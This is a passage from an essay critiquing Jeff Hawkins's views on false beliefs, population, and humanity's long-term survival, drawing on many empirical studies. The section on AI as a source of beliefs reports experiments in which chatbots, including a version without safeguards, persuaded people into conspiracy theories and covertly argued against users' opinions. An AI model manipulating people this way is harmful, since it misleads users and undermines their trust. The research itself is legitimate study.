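| Peak population | About 10.3 billion | About 9 billion |
| Year of peak | Mid-2080s | Around 2056 |

Most future population growth has little to do with how many children people now want. Even if every couple had only enough children to replace themselves, the population would keep growing for decades, because the large generations born when families were bigger are now having children, while the generations dying are much smaller. The United Nations attributes 79 percent of the growth through 2054, about 1.4 billion people, to this momentum. The earlier boom happened because medicine, sanitation and better food kept more children alive, not because people wanted more children.

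Hawkins can explain part of the decline in birth rates. Natural selection gave people a desire for sex and a fondness for babies, which reliably produced large families until contraception broke the connection. But the same drives are compatible with both five children per woman and the 0.87 that Aris reports for Singapore in 2025, so they can't explain the difference. Singapore has spent heavily on incentives for parents, but its rate has kept falling. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick found the steepest declines in low- and middle-income countries and among poorer, less educated women. In the abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026), they conjecture that modern life makes a third child expensive and childlessness cheap. Since genes did not change within two generations, the explanation has to involve something else that changed in that time.

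His idea that genes and beliefs can help each other spread is more convincing. The Amish, a Christian community in North America that favours large families, have been doubling in number about every twenty years. If such groups keep having many children, and most of those children stay, they could eventually reverse the worldwide decline in birth rates. But that would take many generations, and children often abandon the beliefs they were raised with.

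Some philosophers and economists worry instead about population decline. Geruso and Spears (2023) warn that if fertility rates already normal in much of the world lasted, the human population would shrink quickly. A much smaller population might not survive a disaster that a larger one could withstand. Continued population growth can still add to emissions in the coming decades, but in most countries the supposedly unruly drive Hawkins chose as his example already produces too few births to sustain the population.

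### Climate beliefs and group loyalty

Hawkins argues that people deny climate change mainly because they cannot check it for themselves. If so, people who understand science better should agree more about the danger. Dan Kahan and colleagues tested this idea in *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy on perceived climate change risks* (2012). They asked 1,540 American adults to rate the risk from climate change from 0 to 10, and tested their knowledge of basic science and their ability to reason with numbers. They also measured whether each person's outlook was more hierarchical and individualistic or more egalitarian and communal.

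People who did better on the tests were slightly less worried overall, but the relationship was very weak. The correlation with concern was −0.05 for science knowledge and −0.09 for numeracy. The direction of the relationship depended on people's outlook. Higher scorers were somewhat more worried among egalitarians and less worried among hierarchical individualists, so the two groups disagreed most among the members best equipped to understand the evidence.

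Kahan's explanation is that a person's opinion about the climate has almost no effect on the climate but can lose them friends. So it makes sense for each person to believe what their group believes, and people who are good with numbers are also good at finding reasons to do so. The study measured people only once, so it cannot show that learning science made their views diverge. But its results are hard to reconcile with the idea that denial comes mainly from a lack of access to the evidence.

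Hawkins mentions like-minded company and blames the old brain for hostility to outsiders, but he doesn't combine these points into an explanation like Kahan's. He told Fridman that the neocortex models other people much as it models anything else. Kahan's results suggest that other people also affect what someone believes, because a person may hold a belief in order to belong.

### How much harm misinformation does

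Hawkins assumes that false beliefs spread widely enough to put everyone at risk. Ceren Budak and colleagues challenged a common version of this assumption in *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (2024), a review in *Nature*. They found that most people see little false or inflammatory content online, and that exposure is concentrated in a small fringe already motivated to look for it. They also thought the public blames recommendation algorithms too much. But they warned that the evidence comes mainly from the United States and Western Europe, and that a small fringe can still do serious damage.

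Ullrich Ecker and colleagues disagreed in a commentary in the same journal, *Misinformation poses a bigger threat to democracy than you might think* (2024). They cited the false claim that fraud decided the 2020 American presidential election. Such a belief can matter a lot even if the average person rarely encounters it on social media, because politicians also spread it and people act on it.

If Budak and colleagues are right that average exposure to misinformation is low, that is some reason to worry less about climate denial, which does its harm only when many people believe it. But low average exposure doesn't reduce the danger from a small group that wants to bring about the end of the world.

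In *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook* (2024), Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand found a different problem with the emphasis on falsehood. They measured in experiments how much various headlines reduced people's intention to be vaccinated against COVID-19, then combined the results with data on how many Facebook users had seen each story. Stories that fact-checkers had flagged as false were persuasive, but few people saw them. Unflagged stories that raised doubts about vaccines reduced vaccination intentions about 46 times as much in total. Among the most widely seen was an accurate newspaper report about a healthy doctor who had died two weeks after his vaccination, which invited a conclusion that the evidence did not support. People can thus form the kind of false belief that concerns Hawkins from accurate reporting.

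### Arguing people out of false beliefs

If viral false beliefs resisted contrary evidence as strongly as Hawkins fears, arguing with a conspiracy theorist would be futile. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand tested this in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024). They asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, then responded to that specific evidence over three rounds of conversation, while a control group discussed an unrelated topic with the model.

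Belief in the chosen theory fell by about 20 percent on average and was still lower two months later. About a quarter of the believers no longer thought their theory was likely to be true. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the AI's claims and rated 127 true and one misleading.

In a 2025 follow-up, *Just the facts*, the researchers looked for the reason and found that the conversations stopped working when they told the AI to persuade without factual evidence. Esther Boissin and colleagues (2025) found that the effect persisted when participants thought they were talking to a human expert, so it doesn't depend on special trust in machines.

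These results count against the most pessimistic reading of Hawkins, but they support his view that people also revise their models when they meet evidence they can't explain away. Most believers have apparently never heard a good answer to the exact points that persuaded them. But most of them still believed after a 20 percent reduction, and everyone in the experiments had agreed to the conversation. Kahan's work suggests that beliefs tied more closely to a person's group would be harder to change.

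### The afterlife and the wish for destruction

Hawkins grants that no study contradicts the belief in an afterlife. The danger he describes also requires the belief that God or fate will reward mass destruction. Billions of people expect an afterlife, but most of their religions teach that murder endangers one's place in it.

Jeremy Ginges, Ian Hansen and Ara Norenzayan examined the link between religion and violence in *Religion and Support for Suicide Attacks* (2009). In surveys of Palestinian Muslims, people who attended mosque more often were more likely to support suicide attacks, but people who prayed more often were not. The researchers then telephoned Israeli settlers and asked about a 1994 massacre of Muslims at prayer in Hebron. Among settlers first asked about going to synagogue, 23 percent called the attack heroic, compared with 6 percent of those first asked about praying and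 15 percent of those asked neither question.

If private faith were the main cause, the people who prayed most should have been the most supportive of attacks. Commitment to a group seems to matter more, much as it does with opinions about the climate. However, prayer is only a rough measure of belief in an afterlife, and approving of an attack is very different from carrying one out.

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had the combination that worries Hawkins. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, prophesied a final war and taught that killing people could improve their next life. His followers, who included trained scientists, tried and failed to make weapons from anthrax and botulinum toxin. In 1995 they released the nerve gas sarin in the Tokyo subway, killing more than a dozen people. They had the motive to do more harm but lacked the technical skill, which is why cheaper and easier biotechnology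 makes such groups more frightening.

Fanatics don't have to believe in an afterlife, however. The Khmer Rouge, a communist movement, promised a perfect society in this world and caused the deaths of about a fifth of Cambodia's people in under four years. Both it and Aum were certain that their goals justified any number of deaths. Hawkins's category would be more useful if he named that certainty as the danger, because the category would then include secular as well as religious fanatics and exclude the great majority of believers.

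Apocalyptic belief may do more damage by encouraging people to do nothing than by leading them to hasten the end. The Pew Research Center reported in *How Religion Intersects With Americans' Views on the Environment* (2022) that 39 percent of American adults, about 100 million people, thought humanity was living in the end times. Almost none of them are trying to bring the end closer, but they were less likely than other Americans to regard climate change as a very serious problem. Matthew Billet and colleagues found in *End of world beliefs are common, diverse, and predict how people perceive and respond to global risks* (2026) that people who thought humans would bring about the end were more willing to support drastic preventive measures than people who thought God would.

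### AI as a source of beliefs

When Hawkins wrote about viral beliefs, believers had to spread a belief themselves. A chatbot can now argue for the same belief in separate conversations with millions of people, so the belief can spread without including a duty to tell others, which was one of his three ingredients of a viral belief.

Chatbots can also be very persuasive. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (June 2026) report in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI beat debate champions at changing people's minds and raised nearly three times as much in real donations as professional canvassers did. An earlier study by Hackenburg and colleagues, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people. The models were most persuasive when they filled their answers with factual claims, but techniques that made them more persuasive also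 tended to make those claims less accurate.

In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), Costello and colleagues reversed their own earlier experiment by having GPT-4o argue either for or against a conspiracy theory that the participant was unsure about. A version without safeguards raised belief as effectively as it lowered it, and the standard version raised it almost as much. This fits Hawkins's claim that a belief can spread whether or not it is true. But truth had some advantage, because the model became much worse at promoting conspiracies when the researchers told it to use only accurate information, and a later corrective conversation undid the beliefs the model had created.

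Secret influence seems much weaker than open argument. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (November 2026), Yamil Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla gave 3,160 people a chatbot that covertly argued against their opinion on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, their opinions had moved by the equivalent of one percentage point. A single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly moved them by 21. Opinions on economic policy are easier to change than a person's religion or political identity, so the larger effect may not apply to the beliefs Hawkins fears most.

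## His remedies and whether they would work

There are few ways to intervene against inherited drives and beliefs that people can't check, and Hawkins considers most of them. He presents his remedies from chapter 13 to the end of the book, most of them as options for discussion. They differ in what would survive if they succeeded.

| Proposal | Place in the book | What it would save |
|---|---|---|
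| Birth control and more power for women | Chapter 13 | People as they are |
| Teaching everyone how brains form beliefs | Final Thoughts | People as they are |
| A settlement on Mars | Chapter 16 | Some people, elsewhere |
| Editing genes to reduce aggression | Chapter 16 | People with altered drives |
| An archive and a signal orbiting the Sun | Chapter 15 | A record of humanity |
| Intelligent machines that travel to other stars | Chapter 16 | Knowledge, which the machines could extend |

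### Blocking the result of a drive

Birth control is Hawkins's example of the neocortex thwarting the old brain, because it satisfies the drive and blocks the result.

Offering contraceptives lowers fertility, up to a point. In 1977 health workers in Matlab, a rural district of Bangladesh, began offering them to women at home in about half of 141 villages. Shareen Joshi and Paul Schultz report in *Family Planning and Women's and Children's Health* (2013) that by 1996 fertility was about 17 percent lower in those villages than in the others. But Lant Pritchett found in *Desired Fertility and the Impact of Population Policies* (1994) that the number of children women said they wanted accounted for about 90 percent of the difference in fertility between countries. Contraceptives mostly help people have the families they want, and what they want has changed. Empowering women is therefore the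 more important half of the remedy, because it affects both how many children women want and whether they have that many. But fertility is already so low that neither half can do much more about population growth.

The method has other uses. Someone with an electric car and clean electricity can travel as much as before with far lower emissions. A rule that two officers must agree to launch a missile stops either from acting alone, though it doesn't change their tempers. The drive for dominance is harder to satisfy harmlessly, because one leader usually wins at another's expense.

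### Teaching people how their brains work

In the book's closing plea, which he repeated to Fridman, Hawkins says everyone should learn while growing up that the brain builds a model of the world, that the model is not the world itself, and how it can go wrong. The lessons would not tell children which beliefs are right. Two people who disagreed would understand that they had different information, would not hold the disagreement against each other, and could look for a way to test their beliefs. Hawkins contrasts this with raising children on dogma, including the dogma that certain other people are bad.

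Meytal Nasie and colleagues came close to testing this in *Overcoming the Barrier of Narrative Adherence in Conflicts* (2014). They taught Jewish and Palestinian citizens of Israel about naive realism, the tendency to assume that one sees the world as it is and that anyone who disagrees is biased or ignorant. Afterwards, participants with hawkish views were more open to the other side's account of the conflict. This is encouraging because these are the people Hawkins most needs to reach. But greater openness on a questionnaire doesn't show that they would vote or fight differently.

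Short lessons have a mixed record. Sumitra Badrinathan gave people in the Indian state of Bihar an hour of training at home in spotting misinformation. She reported in *Educative Interventions to Combat Misinformation* (2021) that it made no difference on average, and that supporters of the governing party got worse at recognising false stories that favoured their side. *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (2025), by Rakoen Maertens and colleagues, reports five experiments with more than 11,000 people. Texts and videos warning about manipulation could still help a month later, while the effect of games faded sooner. Reminders made the benefit last longer, which suggests that people had mostly forgotten the lesson.

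Longer courses seem to work better. Badrinathan returned to Bihar with Priyadarshi Amar and colleagues to test a course taught over several months. Their trial, *Countering Misinformation Early* (2025), involved about 13,500 teenagers. Those who took the course became better at telling true claims from false ones and relied less on unreliable sources. The effects were still there four months after the course, and the students' parents had improved too. This is the best support for Hawkins's plan, because he also wants the lessons to be part of growing up, but four months is too short to show whether the effects last a lifetime.

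A course could also teach the wrong thing. Hawkins told Fridman the world might be better if everyone knew "to be skeptical of every belief", but his flat-Earther is already skeptical, and that skepticism is the problem. Emma Hoes and colleagues found in *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (2024) that common remedies such as fact-checks and media-literacy tips made people doubt true information as well as false. A useful course would have to teach when to trust a source, which is harder than teaching doubt.

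People also apply such lessons to others first. In *The Bias Blind Spot* (2002), Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross had people rate themselves against their peers. Most rated themselves above average, and after reading about this tendency, most still insisted their ratings were accurate or too modest. The study of science literacy also supports this, since skilled reasoners in it used their skill to defend their own side.

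Education on this scale could plausibly reduce climate denial, but even if schools reached 99 percent of children, the remaining 1 percent would be more than enough people to form an apocalyptic cult.

### Moving people or changing them

A settlement on Mars would give the species a second home if something ruined the Earth. Hawkins told Fridman that neither of them was likely to want to live there soon, and that intelligent machines, perhaps 10,000 of them, would have to go first to build the habitat. He also admits that settlers would take their old brains along. The settlement would therefore offer less protection against a war involving both planets than against a disaster confined to one, such as a pandemic. To provide that protection, it would have to be able to survive without supplies from Earth.

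Editing genes to make people less aggressive would instead address the cause. Hawkins says he doesn't see why "the path of unguided evolution is preferable" to one that people choose. The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu had already gone further in *Unfit for the Future* (2012), calling for research into moral enhancement, meaning drugs or genetic changes that would make people more altruistic or less aggressive, to supplement moral education. They argue that human morality evolved in small groups with simple tools, which left people attached to family and neighbours, inclined to discount the future, and nearly indifferent to the number of strangers who suffer. In their view, modern technology lets people with these limits destroy civilisation, and voters in democracies will not accept the sacrifices that would prevent it.

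They trust intelligence less than Hawkins does. In an earlier paper, from 2008, they warned that making people more intelligent could increase the danger, because it takes only a few malicious people to misuse a weapon, and greater intelligence would give more people the means to do so.

The best-known objection came from the bioethicist John Harris in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2011). Harris argues that being good has value only if a person could have done otherwise, or was "free to fall" in Milton's phrase, so people whose biology ruled out cruelty would deserve no credit for kindness. Persson and Savulescu reply that some people are already kind by temperament and nobody thinks them less free. They argue that a person with stronger sympathy would still weigh reasons and choose. They also imagine a "God Machine" that prevents a murder by changing the would-be murderer's intention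 at the last moment. They concede that the machine would take away a freedom, but say this freedom may be worth less than the victims' lives.

Persson and Savulescu's reply to Harris works well, at least for mild enhancement, but the practical difficulty is more serious. If a handful of unenhanced people can cause a catastrophe, nearly everyone would have to be enhanced, including those who would refuse, and only a very powerful state could enforce that. The state's officials would themselves be unenhanced. Persson and Savulescu acknowledge that flawed people would have to develop these methods and use them wisely.

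No one knows which changes to make, either. Carsten De Dreu and colleagues gave Dutch men the hormone oxytocin, which has a reputation for increasing trust, and found in *Oxytocin promotes human ethnocentrism* (2011) that it made them favour their own group more. Hill Ip and colleagues combined data on 87,485 children in *Genetic association study of childhood aggression across raters, instruments, and age* (2021) and found no single genetic variant with a clear effect, although twin studies suggest that about half the variation in childhood aggression is inherited. A different analysis of the same data picked out three genes, all of which earlier research had linked to education. Editing an embryo for calmness might change other traits too, and it would take decades for enough edited children to grow up to matter.

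### Uploading and merging

Many people who worry about extinction hope to leave biology behind by copying a mind into a computer or connecting brains to machines. Hawkins rejects both in chapter 14. Copying the neocortex would not be enough, because a person's emotions and sense of their own body depend on the rest of the brain. The Humanist's reviewer compared the cortex to a graphics processor, which greatly extends a computer's main processor but can't run without it. So an upload would have to include the old brain, and with it the drives that Hawkins blames for the danger. Even with a perfect copy, the original person would still die, because the copy would be a second person who started with the same memories and then lived a separate life.

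Hawkins told Fridman that surgery was a lesser obstacle to merging brains with machines than understanding the neurons involved. Engineers would have to know what kind of neuron each wire touched, what that neuron was doing and how its timing worked, and nobody can find that out today. He called the gain "marginal" and the prospect a little sad. He thought it would be simpler to build a separate machine much smarter than he was, let it read Wikipedia, and talk to it than to burden it with his brain. He also doesn't think AI threatens people, so he doesn't share the reason advocates often give for merging, which is that it would help people keep up with AI.

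### Leaving a record

The remaining proposals are for the case where humanity does not survive. In *Estate Planning for Humanity*, a 2021 excerpt from chapter 15 adapted for the magazine Noema, Hawkins imagines that humans die out and another intelligent species evolves on Earth 50 million years later. By then every document and film would be gone. He would put an archive on several satellites in different orbits around the Sun. They would update automatically from a source such as Wikipedia until civilisation failed, and nothing could erase the stored data. Their electronics would stop working soon afterwards, so the finders would have to be able to fetch a satellite and extract the data.

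Alexey Turchin and David Denkenberger made a similar proposal in *Surviving global risks through the preservation of humanity's data on the Moon* (2018). They would send the data as extra cargo on landers already bound for the Moon, bury it under the surface, and mark the place with a large geometric pattern of trenches or small craters. They want the data to last about 100 million years. Their plan improves on Hawkins's because it doesn't depend on a stable orbit and because a pattern on the Moon is easier to notice than a dead satellite. They also hope to save humans, whereas Hawkins wants to leave a record for someone else. They would include human DNA so that the next civilisation might bring *Homo sapiens* back, and an account of how humanity died so that the finders might avoid the same end.

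Hawkins's second idea is to leave a long-lasting signal that could be detected from other stars. He compares the galaxy to a party at which guests arrive at random times. If the galaxy has been able to support intelligent life for 10 billion years and a technological species lasts 10,000, then each guest at a six-hour party stays for a fiftieth of a second. The expected number of other species detectable at any moment is *N* × *L* / *T*, where *N* is the number of species that ever arise, *L* is how long each stays detectable and *T* is how long the galaxy has been able to support intelligent life. With 10,000 species, the expected number is 0.01, so almost every species would find no others. If each left a signal that lasted a billion years, the expected number would be 1,000.

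The signal has to run without maintenance, which rules out radio. Astronomers can detect a planet by the slight dimming of its star when the planet passes in front of it, so Hawkins suggests putting objects into orbit that would block sunlight in a pattern no planet could produce. The astronomer Luc Arnold had discussed such artificial transits in 2005. Hawkins says people already have the means to build this system, but that is doubtful. The Earth dims the Sun by less than 0.01 percent when it passes in front of it. A screen with the same effect would need to cover about 127 million square kilometres. At ten grams per square metre, roughly the weight of solar-sail film, it would weigh over a billion tonnes. Rockets currently put a few thousand tonnes into orbit each year.

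In *A New Theory of Intelligence*, his review of the book, the writer Calum Chace asks why nobody has seen such a signal from anyone else, and suggests that perhaps nobody is there. The lack of signals is weak evidence for that so far, because NASA's Kepler telescope watched only about 150,000 stars in its main search, out of at least 100 billion in the galaxy. Even if 1,000 such signals were running, the chance that Kepler had looked at one would be roughly 1 in 700.

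Chace also thinks advertising the Earth's position is reckless. Hawkins replies in the excerpt that hostile visitors would have to be able to make the journey, want something they could get only here, and yet need help finding the Earth. He adds that any species able to cross the galaxy must have survived its own false beliefs and aggression. That last claim is shaky because a species might survive by suppressing violence among its own members while staying ruthless towards everyone else, which is how Hawkins describes much of human history.

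None of this makes extinction less likely. Hawkins claims the project would still benefit the living by keeping them aware of the threats they face and by giving human life a kind of purpose even if humanity failed. He offers no evidence that it would keep people aware, and it would give purpose only to people who share his view of what matters.

### Machines that carry the knowledge away

The Sun will eventually make the Earth uninhabitable. Hawkins doubts that biological creatures will ever travel between the stars, so he would send intelligent machines instead. He told Fridman that they would be conscious and would represent human knowledge and history, but would not be copies of anyone. He compared them to children, who also outlive their parents and know things their parents did not. He said that if he and Fridman were the last people on Earth, he would feel better knowing such machines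 had left. He wanted people to stay on Earth as long as they could.

He later discussed the idea in *Building a Knowledge-Preserving AGI to Live Beyond Us*, an episode of Daniel Faggella's podcast The Trajectory. The episode is part of a series on "worthy successors", posthuman intelligences that would deserve to steer the future. In this larger role, the machines would both preserve the knowledge and use it, whereas the archive in chapter 15 would only store it for somebody to find.

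This is hard to reconcile with Hawkins's warning about replication. At the speed of the Voyager probes, a trip to another star takes tens of thousands of years, and every part would wear out on the way. A machine that could replace all its parts, including the tools that make them, could also build a second machine. Hawkins can answer that such machines are at least a century away and would have only the motives their designers gave them, but a machine can replicate without a motive. If the copies vary, those that copy themselves fastest will become the most common, and carrying a library would slow copying. After enough generations, the machines might carry no human knowledge. Engineers could reduce this risk with error-correcting codes, which can make copying mistakes extremely rare, but the codes would have to work for millions of years with nobody checking.

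### Knowledge or genes

In chapter 16, Hawkins gives his reason for going to such lengths. He writes that people can choose whether knowledge or the copying of genes will be the future's "primary driver", and he prefers knowledge. He told Fridman that acquiring knowledge was, for him, the point of life. He thinks genes are a poor thing to live for because they copy themselves whether or not anyone benefits. As far as anyone can tell, knowledge of how the universe works exists only on Earth.

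Hawkins is right that natural selection doesn't determine what people should value, but few people value their genes anyway. Parents love adopted children knowing that they don't share their genes, and a father who runs into a burning house wants to save his daughter, not preserve his genes. Rejecting genes therefore still leaves the much harder choice between knowledge and the people who have it. If an archive of everything in Wikipedia orbited a dead planet with nobody to read it, most people would trade it for one inhabited valley. Hawkins avoids the worst of this problem by making his machines conscious, but then much of the value may come from their experiences rather than their knowledge.

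Hawkins also believes, as Chace quotes him, that "being lost forever is the same as never existing". That would mean the dinosaurs' 160 million years counted for nothing until someone dug up their bones, but an animal that suffered did so whether or not anyone found its skeleton. Fridman disagreed with Hawkins about the contents of the archive for a related reason. He said aliens would already know physics, so we should send a record of human experience, above all love.

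Hawkins asks readers to side with the neocortex's desire to understand the world over the old brain's desire to reproduce. This conflicts with his own theory, in which the neocortex is like a map and has no desires. He also lists curiosity among the old brain's functions.

Steven Byrnes uses Hawkins's book as an example of this mistake in *(Brainstem, Neocortex) ≠ (Base Motivations, Honorable Motivations)* (2021). He describes a tired person deciding whether to exercise, with the brainstem again scoring each thought. "I will go to the gym" gets a low score, while "I will be healthy" gets a high one. Together, the two thoughts may score just high enough for the person to go. If they don't, the idea of being healthy is still rewarding, so the neocortex keeps searching for a plan that would achieve it. Both scores come from the brainstem, even though to the person the desire for health seems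 to come from the neocortex and the desire for rest from the brainstem.

Byrnes also explains why the noble wish usually seems to drive our reasoning. A dieter looking for an excuse to eat sweets soon thinks of broken promises and tight trousers, and those thoughts stop the search. Planning to get fit brings up thoughts that are pleasant to dwell on, such as being someone who keeps promises. Byrnes attributes the pride in keeping promises to social instincts, which are inherited just as hunger is.

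The psychiatrist Scott Alexander objected in the comments that stimulants seem to strengthen noble motives and alcohol to weaken them, as if noble motives came from a different source than other motives. Byrnes replied that the brainstem penalises any plan that takes concentration, and does so more when a person is tired. Noble plans tend to need more concentration, so anything that changes the penalty affects them most. This would explain the pattern without a second source of motives. Byrnes offered it as a hypothesis and said he might change his mind.

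If he is right, Hawkins's preference for knowledge is one inherited desire among others, and one he approves of on reflection. That is a good reason for him to pursue it, but it gives him no special standing against Joel Deerwester, a reader who recoiled from the same passage because he loves his wife and children. Hawkins's plan would also need more engineering. A machine with only an artificial neocortex would have no wish to keep human knowledge or add to it, so somebody would have to give it curiosity before it left for the stars.
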